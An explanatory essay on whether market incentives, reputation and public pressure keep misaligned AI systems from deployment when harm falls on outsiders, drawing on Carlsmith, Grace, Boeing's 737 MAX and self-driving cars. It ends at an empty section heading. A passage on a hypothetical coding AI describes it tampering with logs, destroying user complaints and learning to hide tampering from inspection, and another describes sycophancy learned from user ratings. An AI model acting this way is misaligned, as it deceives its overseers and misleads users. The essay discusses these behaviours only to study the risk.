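# Do commercial incentives keep misaligned AI systems off the market when the harm is spread across society?

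## The decision to deploy an AI system and who pays if it fails

A company that has built a profitable AI system and suspects a fault in it can release the system now or delay the release to look for a fix. An early release brings in revenue and keeps the company level with its rivals. A delay costs money but lowers the chance that the system does harm. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether a company's commercial interest leads it to the choice that is also best for everyone else.

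Two of the largest developers faced versions of this choice in 2026. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had already warned investors that safety measures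 could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue, in a stock-market filing quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a critical newsletter.

Deployment includes more than selling a system. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves development and testing and gains influence over the real world, even if only through people who follow its instructions. A developer that puts a new model to work on its own code has therefore deployed it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei included late internal launches as well as late commercial ones when he wrote of "costly delays". Internal use matters for the argument because it involves no customer who could refuse to buy.

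### Misalignment, misuse and error

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A system can satisfy one of these groups and fail another, so calling it misaligned means little without specifying the group.

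The developer of an AI assistant for the public wants its answers to be true and useful, but checking millions of them would take more experts than any company employs. The developer instead asks users to rate the answers and trains the assistant to earn high ratings. The ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. The proxy usually works, because people tend to prefer answers that help them, but it fails when a user is wrong and likes being told he is right. Suppose a man with a cold asks whether his leftover antibiotics will cure it. If users rate agreement above correction, training makes the assistant more likely to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users even when that means giving them inaccurate or harmful information. Such an assistant is misaligned with its developer's aim and with the man's interest in his health,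 although he may rate its answer highly.

Misuse and error are both different from misalignment. A fraudster who has an assistant write scam letters gets what he asked for, and the harm comes from his intention. If an assistant states the wrong dose of a drug because it lacks the relevant knowledge, it has failed at the task, but nothing in its training rewarded the wrong dose. One rough way to tell error from misalignment is to imagine a more capable version of the system, trained in the same way. It would know the right dose, but it might also be better at working out what each user would like to hear.

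An investigator who sees one bad answer often cannot tell whether it is a plain error or comes from a system that has learned to please its raters. The difference still matters commercially, because buyers complain about plain errors once they notice them, whereas raters tend to like the second kind of failure.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

If a faulty AI system hurts only the people who pay for it, they have a reason to stop paying. Harm to other people doesn't put the same pressure on the seller. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes between a system that does what its operator wants and one that serves the interests of everyone it affects, and attributes the difference to externalities. These occur when an AI system affects other people without their agreement and whoever benefits does not compensate them.

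An AI system can create externalities even when it works as intended. *POTs* (2018), a paper on defences against harmful optimisation systems, gives the example of navigation apps such as Waze, which may do exactly what each driver wants but can worsen congestion for all drivers when heavily used. In other cases, the harm falls mainly on someone other than the buyer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that when courts buy software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, a bias in the estimate is more likely to hurt the defendant than the court. Similarly, when personal data leaks, the person concerned loses far more than the firm or its customers do, and cannot make the data private again. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that in many such cases AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full costs to individuals, organisations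 and society.

Some of this harm is also diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people that each bears little of it and few can trace its source. If a loss of 100 billion dollars fell equally on a hundred banks, each would lose a billion dollars and take legal action. Spread over a billion people, the same loss would be 100 dollars each, less than it would cost any of them to find out who caused it. Bengio and colleagues write that private actors have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace back. A gradual decline of trust in online sources has all three features, and it would be hard to hold any single company liable for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* adds that harm can also fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone for it.

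### The decision rule

Carlsmith splits a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system and the costs and benefits they count. He focuses on systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, but the split works for any suspected fault. A simple rule combines the two parts using five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| B | Benefit of deployment to the company | $50 million |
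| W | Total benefit to everyone, the company included | $200 million |
| Δp | Probability of the harm that deployment adds | 1% |
| H | Total harm if it happens | $100 billion |
| s | Deployer's share: the fraction of H that comes back to whoever decides to deploy | varies |

The company gains by deploying if

B > Δp × s × H

and society gains only if

W > Δp × H.

W usually exceeds B, because buyers get more from a product than they pay for it and some benefits reach people who pay nothing. A tool for scientific discovery, for example, may be worth far more to society than to its developer. Δp includes only the risk that deployment adds, because some risk may exist anyway. A rival may release a similar system, or a model may escape from its test environment before anyone decides to release it. The rule also covers a choice between releasing now and waiting for a fix. B is then what the company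 gains by not waiting, and Δp is the risk that the fix would have removed.

In the worked case, the expected harm is 1% of 100 billion dollars, or 1 billion dollars. The total benefit is 200 million dollars, so society loses 800 million dollars on average if the company deploys the system. The company gains 50 million dollars from deploying and bears a share s of the harm, so it still profits on average whenever s is below 5%.

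The company's share of the harm includes damage to its own operations or people, lost sales, damages and fines. Suppose a disaster does 100 billion dollars of harm. The company would pay 1 billion in damages and half a billion in fines, and would lose 2 billion in profits as customers left. Most companies would call that a catastrophe, but it is only 3.5% of the harm, and the company should still deploy if it cares only about its expected profit. A company worth 5 billion dollars cannot lose more than 5% of the harm, whatever a court orders.

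The 5% figure applies only to this case. With a share of 6%, the company would not deploy this system but would still deploy one with an expected harm of 800 million dollars, four times its total benefit. The two conditions agree at every level of risk only if s equals B/W, which is 25% here. If s is larger, the company may withhold a system that would benefit society overall. For example, if Δp were 0.1%, the expected harm would be 100 million dollars and society would gain from deployment, but a company that bore all of the harm and captured only 50 million dollars of the benefit would not deploy the system.

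A company can even lose more from a failure than the harm the failure caused, because customers may stop buying from it. When a buyer moves to a competitor, the company loses its whole profit on the sale, while society may lose very little. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Whether these losses exceeded the harm depends on how one values the lives lost, but customers cancelled their orders without any court requiring it.

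The rule is a simplification. Real decision-makers also care about prestige, power and the thrill of discovery, and many would hesitate to risk a disaster even at a profit. They also choose how widely to deploy a system, not just whether to, and formal models of that choice show the same gap between private and social interest. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how broadly to use AI and how much to spend on security. More capable AI raises the firm's output, but if the firm's controls are weak, it also comes with wider access to data and systems, so a breach does more damage. When potential losses are high, the firm may respond to a better system by deploying less of it. It does so voluntarily because it bears those losses itself. When part of the loss falls on outsiders, society's loss is larger than the one the firm weighs, so society would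 want a better system used less in more situations than the firm would.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people who use AI assistance. Heavy reliance on it can wear down their ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems. The paper assumes that users value this ability less than society does, and it follows almost directly that they adopt more assistance than is socially best. The ratio of the private to the social weight corresponds to s. The result does not show how large the excess is.

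### Where the disagreement lies

The most hopeful view of the market is that s is large. Customers need to trust what they buy, and a company with a reputation has future sales to lose. A system that visibly misbehaves also earns little, which lowers B. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If engineers cannot give them the right objectives, we should expect companies to struggle to make money from them, so we should not expect the robots to kill many cats.

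On a more pessimistic view, s is tiny because most of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything, and Δp is also tiny for any one company. Bengio and colleagues judge that developers currently internalise only some of the potential cost of the risks. A small Δp does not by itself make a company's interests diverge from society's, since it reduces the expected harm to both. They can diverge when many companies decide separately. For example, ten companies might have similar systems, any one of which would bring the full 1% risk on its own. A company that expects the other nine to release theirs sees almost no added risk in releasing its own, so it would go ahead even if it had to bear all of the harm, although the risk would disappear if all ten held back.

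Other critics doubt that the company knows Δp, because they think the dangerous systems are the ones that do well in every test the developer and the buyers run. There is some evidence that tests miss such faults. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Suppose the company in the worked case estimates Δp at 0.01% when the true figure is 1%. It then expects harm of 10 million dollars against a benefit of 50 million, so it deploys even if it would have to pay for all the harm. Only a share above 500% would stop it. The prospect of such a bill would give the company a strong reason to test more, but if the new tests also miss the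 fault, its estimate won't change.

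## The case that customers' need for trust keeps unsafe systems off the market

A company doesn't need a good estimate of Δp to hold back a product that visibly fails, because such a product stops being worth selling before anyone has to work out the expected harm. Carlsmith opens his discussion of deployment with this argument, including the example of the house-cleaning robots, before turning to its limits. He points out that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than die in crashes all the time. He also expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are in wide use. They may even be too safe, since slightly worse cars could have replaced human drivers earlier and still saved lives.

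The argument also fits language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned a good deal of basic medicine from its training text. Users had trouble getting at that knowledge, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word, not to help them. Carlsmith sees this as something like an alignment problem that limited the product's usefulness. Without needing to be persuaded, developers later trained similar models on human ratings to follow instructions, and the resulting chatbots sold far better than the raw text predictors had.

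How far the argument applies depends on who experiences the fault. If a cleaning robot kills its owner's cat, the owner will know and object. If it kills only the neighbours' cats, out of the owner's sight, the owner might still recommend it to friends. Carlsmith concludes that we should worry less about systems too unreliable to be useful, and more about systems that behave well enough to attract buyers but are still unsafe.

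### The comparison with a bad employee

The argument is stronger when the buyer is a business that gives the system real work to do, because many of the system's faults then show up in the business's own results. Readers debated this in the comments on *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman. One reader imagined a company that has an AI write its software and trains it on results, by running the code, monitoring its resource use and reading what users say in the first hour. Such training rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides problems, for instance by tampering with the logs or destroying users' complaints. The company may discover some of this later and train against it, but that could teach the AI to tamper only where nobody will look.

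Ben Edelman, posting as benedelman, objected that the story requires companies to ignore a danger that researchers have already explained to them. Executives might not listen because everything seems to be going well, or they might accept the danger but carry on for fear of losing out to less careful rivals. Either way, he argued, the AI would have to hide its tampering almost perfectly. If it failed to hide some of the damage, the company's profits would suffer and executives would react. When another reader compared the problem to climate change, Edelman answered that emitters bear almost none of the cost of their emissions. Using a misaligned AI seemed to him more like "employing a very misaligned human employee", keeping shoddy accounts or secretly taking shortcuts in an engineering project. Each of these puts the company itself at serious risk, and companies pay to avoid them. He called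 this a gut intuition and said he was very unsure how much of the cost would fall on outsiders.

Employers manage people they can't fully trust by checking references, auditing the books, requiring a second signature on large payments and giving new staff limited access. A company whose AI bookkeeper invents invoices to make the accounts balance is likely to lose its own money. Because it then bears nearly all of the harm, it has a strong reason to take the same precautions with the AI.

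However, an employee can serve an employer well and still harm other people. A debt collector who bullies debtors costs the agency nothing as long as the money comes in and nobody sues. The comparison is therefore a good reason to expect systems that do what their operators want (operator alignment), but a weaker reason to expect systems that serve everyone they affect (social alignment). Accounting fraud and engineering shortcuts also fit Edelman's argument poorly, since both can go on for years in companies where someone gains from them. In another reply to Barak and Edelman, a reader agreed that risky tampering would almost certainly affect a company's profits, but expected that companies could train away any fault common enough to affect them. Such training might remove only the visible signs of the fault, but that is a separate problem.

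### How a reputation keeps a seller honest

Customers usually have to pay before they know what they have bought. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) found that a seller would still deliver the promised quality even if no court could enforce the promise, as long as honest sales are profitable enough for the seller to fear losing them.

Suppose each customer buys once per period and an honest seller earns a margin m on each sale. The seller can save d per sale by secretly delivering a worse product at the same price. In any period it cheats, there is a chance δ that customers find out and never buy from it again. The interest rate per period is r.

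Cheating once brings in d immediately, but it puts at risk all the margins the seller would have earned from the next period on. A payment of m per period forever is worth m / r today, so the expected loss is δ × m / r. Honesty pays if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

δ × m / r ≥ d,

which is the same as

m ≥ r × d / δ.

Honesty is also at least as profitable as cheating in every period when the inequality above holds. A seller that always cheats would earn m + d per period until customers caught it, and that income is worth (m + d)(1 + r) / (r + δ) today. An honest seller's income is worth m(1 + r) / r.

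The table gives the margin needed when the interest rate is 10% and cheating saves 10 dollars. Its last column adds a 20% chance per period that the seller goes out of business for an unrelated reason.

| Chance of detection per period (δ) | Margin needed | Margin needed if the seller may also go out of business |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $3.75 |
| 50% | $2 | $7.50 |
| 20% | $5 | $18.75 |
| 5% | $20 | $75 |
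| 1% | $100 | $375 |

If customers always detect cheating, a margin of 1 dollar is enough to deter a seller who would save 10 dollars by cheating. If they have only a 5% chance of detecting it, the margin has to be 20 dollars.

A trusted seller's reputation premium is the extra margin it earns on each sale and would lose if customers caught it selling bad quality. Competition doesn't remove this premium, because buyers who understand the seller's position will distrust a price too low to leave it anything to lose. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers compete instead by spending on things like brand names and advertising, which become worthless if customers leave. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explains the premium as the return on an earlier investment. A new seller has to offer good products at the price of bad ones until buyers learn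 to trust it, and the premium later pays back that investment. Buyers in his basic model discover the true quality after one period, which makes δ 100% and the premium r × d, or 1 dollar here. Klein and Leffler likewise assume that news of a cheat reaches every customer. Both papers therefore describe the top row of the table, where reputation works best.

AI services satisfy one of the model's conditions well, that customers buy repeatedly. Many customers pay by the month or by the amount they use, so they can leave within weeks if disappointed. Short periods between sales help because little interest builds up. With a monthly interest rate of 0.8% and a 5% chance of detection each month, a margin of 1.60 dollars per sale is enough to make a 10-dollar saving not worth the risk.

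It is harder for customers to notice a failure and trace it to the seller. The cause could also be their own mistake, bad luck or another company's software, and an app may run on a model whose developer they have never heard of. If customers notice half of all failures and trace a tenth of those to the right company, δ is 5%, and the seller needs twenty times the margin it would need if customers noticed every failure and traced it correctly.

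Customers' need for trust also restrains a seller only if the seller expects future profits that it could lose. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it next year has less reason to protect its reputation, as the last column of the table suggests. A young company that sells at a loss may still have reason to do so, because most of its value may lie in the profits it hopes to earn later.

The inequality does not include the size of the harm. A seller with a million customers and an annual margin of 20 dollars on each has future profits worth 200 million dollars at 10% interest. Damage to its reputation can cost it no more than that, whether its fault costs those customers 10 million dollars or costs strangers 10 billion. Reputation gives a seller a reason to deliver what its customers care about, so it protects other people only if customers care about them or the same fault hurts both.

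### Self-driving cars and social media

Harm is much easier to trace in some industries than in others. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares two industries that rely on AI. When a self-driving car hits someone, the public can see whose car it was, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Of the four self-driving companies Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, Waymo deployed its cars cautiously, was open about its results and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively, did worse on safety and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its own customers, was facing lawsuits and regulators, and they leave its fate open. They believe that safety was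 a cause of commercial success in this industry.

Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees. Critics blame these recommendation systems for many social ills, but researchers still disagree about how much harm they do. A user who has grown unhappier over several years can't easily say which app was responsible, or whether any was. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenue with benefit to society.

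Even small failures of self-driving cars attract attention. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars at dark junctions sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer. Videos of stalled cars appeared on social media, the local news covered them and a city supervisor called for a hearing. By June 2025, Waymo's cars had already driven almost 100 million miles with 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury, according to company statistics quoted by the commentator Mathew Ingram.

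Faulty cars did reach the road, though. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* lists four crashes between October 2021 and March 2023 that it attributes to software. In one, a lorry hit a concrete barrier, and in another, a Cruise car ran into the back of a bus. The Fulcrum reported that Cruise later paused all its operations after a series of incidents, including one in which its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Carlsmith expected the cars to be safe by the time they were common, not from the first day, so these cases are compatible with his claim, but they do mean that some of the learning happened on public streets.

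Cruise's failure is also weaker evidence for the market than it appears. The person its car dragged was a pedestrian, not a customer, and Narayanan and Kapoor say Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence. The harm hurt the company mainly because a regulator acted on it. The law also helped the public learn about failures. The Fulcrum notes that once companies had to report all accidents, there turned out to be many more than the public had known about. So self-driving cars support the claim that companies suffer when they cause visible harm, but regulators made much of that harm visible and imposed some of the consequences.

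### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft meet the conditions of the reputation model better than most products. Airlines are expert buyers who come back for decades, and officials investigate every major crash. Even so, faulty automation, though not AI, contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Software that Boeing had added to the aircraft repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to wrong readings from a single sensor.

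Boeing's annual report for 2019 listed costs that add up to 18.6 billion dollars, not counting the profit on lost orders. Boeing recorded 8.3 billion for concessions to customers, net of insurance, and 6.3 billion in higher production costs, and it expected about 4 billion more in abnormal production costs, mostly in 2020. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the company agreed to settle for just over 2.5 billion dollars. Of this, 1.77 billion was for airlines, which Boeing had already set aside, and 500 million was for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was 243.6 million dollars, little more than 1% of the costs Boeing had reported a year earlier.

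A rough comparison suggests that Boeing's share of the harm was large. US transport officials valued a prevented death at about $11 million at the time, which would put the 346 deaths at $3.8 billion. The full harm was greater because airlines and passengers also suffered from the loss of the aircraft. Even so, Boeing may have lost about as much as the rest of society, or more. If a large deployer's share of the harm were enough to keep unsafe products off the market, it should have kept this aircraft off the market.

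Customers' need for trust did not keep Boeing's 737 MAX off the market, and hundreds of the aircraft were in service by the time of the second crash. Perhaps the people in charge thought a disaster very unlikely. A company would skip a 1-billion-dollar redesign that rules out a 20-billion-dollar loss if it put the chance of that loss below 5%. The people who cut corners may also not be the ones who bear the losses. According to the Department of Justice, two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's new software. As a result, manuals and training materials for American airlines did not mention it. Boeing's shareholders bore much of the later loss.

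The market's response was also slower and milder than in the model. Airlines kept flying the aircraft for more than four months after the first crash, and most regulators grounded it only after the second. Few customers could abandon Boeing altogether, because Airbus was the only other large maker of such aircraft and had a waiting list of several years. Boeing resumed deliveries in December 2020, after the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly. Much of the cost came from the grounding, during which Boeing could not deliver the planes it had built, so the penalty would probably have been smaller and later without regulators.

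### Pressure before release

Boeing's penalty came after people had died, but Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the most capable AI systems would face pressure before release. His March 2023 essay, *Want to win the AGI race*, addresses people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as humans across most kinds of intellectual work, and who see safety as a distraction from the race. Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, told them that alignment could be the binding constraint on deployment, meaning the obstacle that determines when they can release anything. He argued that society would not allow a company to deploy a system that many people thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity.

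His main evidence was how suddenly public attention can shift. He recalled that in February 2020 hardly anyone seemed worried about covid, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. By early 2023 the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and in polls a majority wanted AI regulated like medicines. He expected more frightening demonstrations to follow, such as an AI that designs a bioweapon. He thought no board would approve a release while newspapers reported that serious experts expected it to hurt people. A company that could only say its system would "probably not" go haywire might have to delay releasing it.

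Most of this pressure comes from voters, journalists, employees and governments, but its source may not matter much to the company. A model the company cannot release earns nothing from customers, so the company has a commercial reason to pay for alignment even if the pressure itself has little to do with the market. Aschenbrenner adds that this holds even if the obstacle is uncertain. If a model would earn 10 billion dollars, and there is a 50% chance that the company could release it only with a convincing alignment method, the method is worth up to 5 billion dollars. A commenter on *Want to win the AGI race* observed that safety work would then complement capabilities work, because a company would need both to deploy a powerful system.

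Aschenbrenner also doubts that a developer could deploy a future model throughout the economy without being able to ensure that it obeys the law. A bank that let such a model handle its customers' accounts could be liable for the model's actions, so it might refuse to buy the model even without a public campaign.

Still, public pressure creates a reliable incentive only if experts recognise the danger and broadly agree about it, governments listen to them, and someone has the power to stop a release. A rule that covers only sales would leave the company free to use the model internally. Aschenbrenner expects the response to be clumsy and concedes that it could be totally ineffectual. A public backlash can hold back an industry, as it did with nuclear power in many countries where people feared an accident near their homes. But that backlash affected careful operators as well as careless ones,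 and a company that expects to suffer for its rivals' accidents gains less from avoiding its own.

Developers have released many more capable models since 2023 without even a near-consensus that they know how to align superhuman systems. Aschenbrenner was writing about systems more capable than those, so the releases do not refute him, but public concern has so far imposed a much lower standard than he described. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is closer to what he predicted, although OpenAI said the model had missed the company's own standard.

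His argument could also have unwelcome effects if companies believed it. He asks in a footnote whether they would keep their alignment methods secret once those methods gave them a competitive advantage. Other developers would then have to rediscover the methods or release less safe systems. Another commenter worried that telling developers they are in an arms race with China, even to interest them in safety, could encourage them to go faster.

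Public pressure can make a company consider people who never bought from it, which lost sales alone seldom do. But it usually takes a disaster, or a credible warning of one, to make enough people care at the same time. Losses of a few dollars each, spread over millions of people, are much less likely to provoke that pressure.

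## The case that each company bears too little of the harm to hold back

In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, Katja Grace argues that knowing an AI system could cause human extinction would probably not remove the incentive to deploy it. This is despite the fact that the people who built, sold and bought the system would suffer along with everyone else. Grace writes about extinction, the harm people have most reason to avoid, but her reasoning applies to any harm that many people share.

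She relies on two premises. The first is that someone can personally gain more from adding to a shared risk than they stand to lose, even if they care unusually much about the outcome. The second is that a person who believes others will take the same risk anyway has even less reason to hold back.

Many decent people meet the three conditions that must hold for the personal loss to be too small to deter them from using the system. They benefit materially from using it. The disaster is uncertain, or far enough away that they can enjoy the benefit first. And they don't value humanity's survival radically more than everything else they want.

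### The AI lawyer and the researcher

Grace imagines a client who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes the AI has poor motives and pursues its own goals, and that shifting money and work to such systems is gradually taking power away from humanity. He cares about that, but his one case contributes very little to it, and refusing the AI would cost him $9,900.

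The private cost can be far smaller than the social cost, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 100 million such cases would together cause the loss of power, each contributing equally, and that each of the world's 8 billion people would pay 1,000 dollars to prevent it. The total loss is then 8 trillion dollars, so each case does 80,000 dollars of harm, about eight times what the client saves. The client's own share of that harm is a thousandth of a cent, or one cent if he would pay a million dollars to prevent the loss.

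An agreement among all 100 million clients to hire human lawyers would not help, because each would give up 9,900 dollars in savings to avoid a loss of 1,000. Most of the harm falls on the other 7.9 billion people, who save nothing.

Grace's other example is a researcher who can deploy the largest model yet or try to have the project called off. The researcher believes models become a threat to humanity at some size but doesn't know which, and she puts the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1%. Calling off the project would badly damage her career. Grace supposes the researcher values humanity's future a lot, but not ten times as much as her career.

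If she would lose her whole career by stopping the project, a 1% risk to humanity's future justifies stopping only if she values that future more than a hundred times as much as her career. If she values it ten times as much, avoiding the risk is worth giving up at most a tenth of her career's value. The threshold is higher if she might fail to stop the project. With a 10% chance of success and her whole career at stake, she would have to value humanity's future a thousand times as much as her career.

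Many people would say that humanity's future matters more than a thousand careers, and a few researchers would resign over it. But a company can usually replace them, probably with people who think the risk is smaller or mind it less.

### The belief that others will do it anyway

Suppose the researcher could certainly stop her own project, but thinks a competitor might deploy an equally dangerous model anyway. Her decision then matters only if the competitor would not deploy one. The table shows how this changes the value she must place on humanity's future before she stops, again assuming that she would lose her whole career by stopping.

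| Chance that the model is dangerous | Chance that someone else deploys one like it anyway | Value of humanity's future needed for her to stop, in careers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 99% | 10,000 |

Grace points out that when many people choose independently and all believe the systems will spread anyway, even those who would refuse if the decision were theirs alone have a reason to go ahead.

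The strength of that reason depends on whether the belief is true. The belief is fairly safe for the client choosing a lawyer, since his refusal will not affect millions of other clients, but much less safe for one of the few companies that can build the most capable models. If its nearest competitor is six months behind, holding back delays the risk by six months, and someone may find a fix in that time. Its competitors may also hold back, since waiting is easier when the leader waits too. And the belief is convenient for anyone who wants to deploy, so people may be more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

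Delay weakens the incentive further. Grace expects many AI disasters to take decades to develop after the decisions that caused them, and people care much less about future strangers than about their present selves. As evidence, she notes that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. Many also say they don't care about humanity's long-run existence for its own sake.

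She gives the example of an AI system that mines coal as aggressively as it can. The system may be profitable for the people who run the mining company, but if it gains enough resources and control, it could mine coal to a destructive degree, harming them along with everyone else. That harm would come too late to have much effect on their decision to use the system. A company that discounts future losses at 10% a year treats a loss of $100 million in 30 years as a loss of $5.7 million today. A manager who plans to leave in five years may not count it at all.

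### How small risks add up

Carlsmith similarly argues that a single deployment by a company may add little to the risk of a catastrophe, either because the system will probably behave well or because it could do only limited damage. But these small risks add up over time and across many companies. Many systems can together cause a catastrophe even if nobody coordinates them and no single deployment would have been enough.

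Suppose 100 companies each deploy a system with a 1% chance of serious failure, and the failures are independent. Each company could truthfully say that its own system is very likely to be safe, but the chance that all 100 work safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. Cutting the risk of each system to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but with 1,000 such systems it is back to about 63%.

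If each failure does its own damage, every company adds its full 1% to the total. But suppose one failure would be so complete that a later one could do no further harm. The hundredth company to deploy then adds only 0.37 percentage points to the overall risk, because there is already a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 will fail. This gives it a better excuse for deploying than the first company had, although its system is just as dangerous.

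Real AI systems are seldom independent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Even models developed separately by different companies may share weaknesses. If all 100 products ran on one model with a 1% chance of a serious fault, the chance of any failure would be only 1%, but all 100 would fail together. The expected number of failures is the same as it would be if the products were independent, but society can usually cope better with one failed product than with a hundred at once.

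Developers can also learn from early failures, as the makers of self-driving cars did. That doesn't change the 63% chance of at least one failure, but it can make later systems safer. It helps only if people notice the first failure and can recover from it.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI outputs which are each acceptable can add up to severe harm through repetition and feedback. Such harm is difficult to assess because no single event clearly breaks a safety requirement, and it may get less attention than a catastrophe because people find it harder to picture. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar argument about threats to humanity's survival. It defends the hypothesis that many smaller risks could compound over time until society can't recover, whereas most discussions focus on a sudden event caused by an extremely powerful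 system. In both cases, a company looking at its own product would see very little to worry about.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) models one such process, in which people let AI do thinking they would otherwise practise themselves. As they practise less, society becomes less able to check what AI produces. That ability is a public good, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they help maintain it. Each user treats society's overall fragility as fixed and so ignores their own small contribution to it. In the model, all users would prefer a world with less AI use, but each keeps using it heavily so as not to fall behind. The paper assumes that heavy use does this damage, so it shows why users would not correct the problem themselves but not how serious the problem is.

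Such gradual harm is diffuse, delayed and hard to trace, but companies can also have little incentive to invest in safety when the harm is concentrated. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price doesn't reflect. Even concentrated harm can be hard to trace to a particular decision, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility, and much of the information about how companies manage risks is private.

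### What society would pay to reduce the risk

The size of the gap between private and social incentives depends on how much safety is worth to society as a whole. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates this with the method governments use for road safety and pollution. US officials value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

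In his main calculation, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level of spending falls to 8.3% of output a year.

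Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations over a wide range of them. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of output a year. The best level of spending was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in a third, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. These figures all leave out people not yet born. When Jones added a future generation the size of the present one to his main calculation, the best level of spending rose from 15.8% to 29.5%.

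The exact percentages deserve little trust, but the model shows why individuals would not spend such sums on their own. In the main calculation, each person's first dollar buys them about 3 dollars' worth of safety, because some 340 million other Americans pay a dollar too. If only one person paid, the country would still gain 3 dollars, but that person would get back about a hundred-millionth of a dollar, so a purely selfish person would pay nothing even if they agreed with all of Jones's assumptions.

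Unlike a citizen, a company controls the system and can reduce the risk directly, but it too receives only a small part of the benefit. Jones writes that the actions of AI companies clearly have "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh sees the same problem in *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury. Spending on more capable AI brings private gains, whereas most of the gains from spending on safety go to society, including the company's rivals. The costs of prevention also come immediately and fall on a few, while its benefits come later and are spread widely, so Leigh expects markets to produce too little of it.

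*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but for most risks held developers, governments and other rule-setting bodies mainly responsible. The paper points out that the public is also most vulnerable to plane crashes and the side effects of medicines, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Those industries have well-established ways of making the responsible parties act, but the paper finds that comparable arrangements for AI are at an early stage or missing.

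### Leaded petrol and climate change

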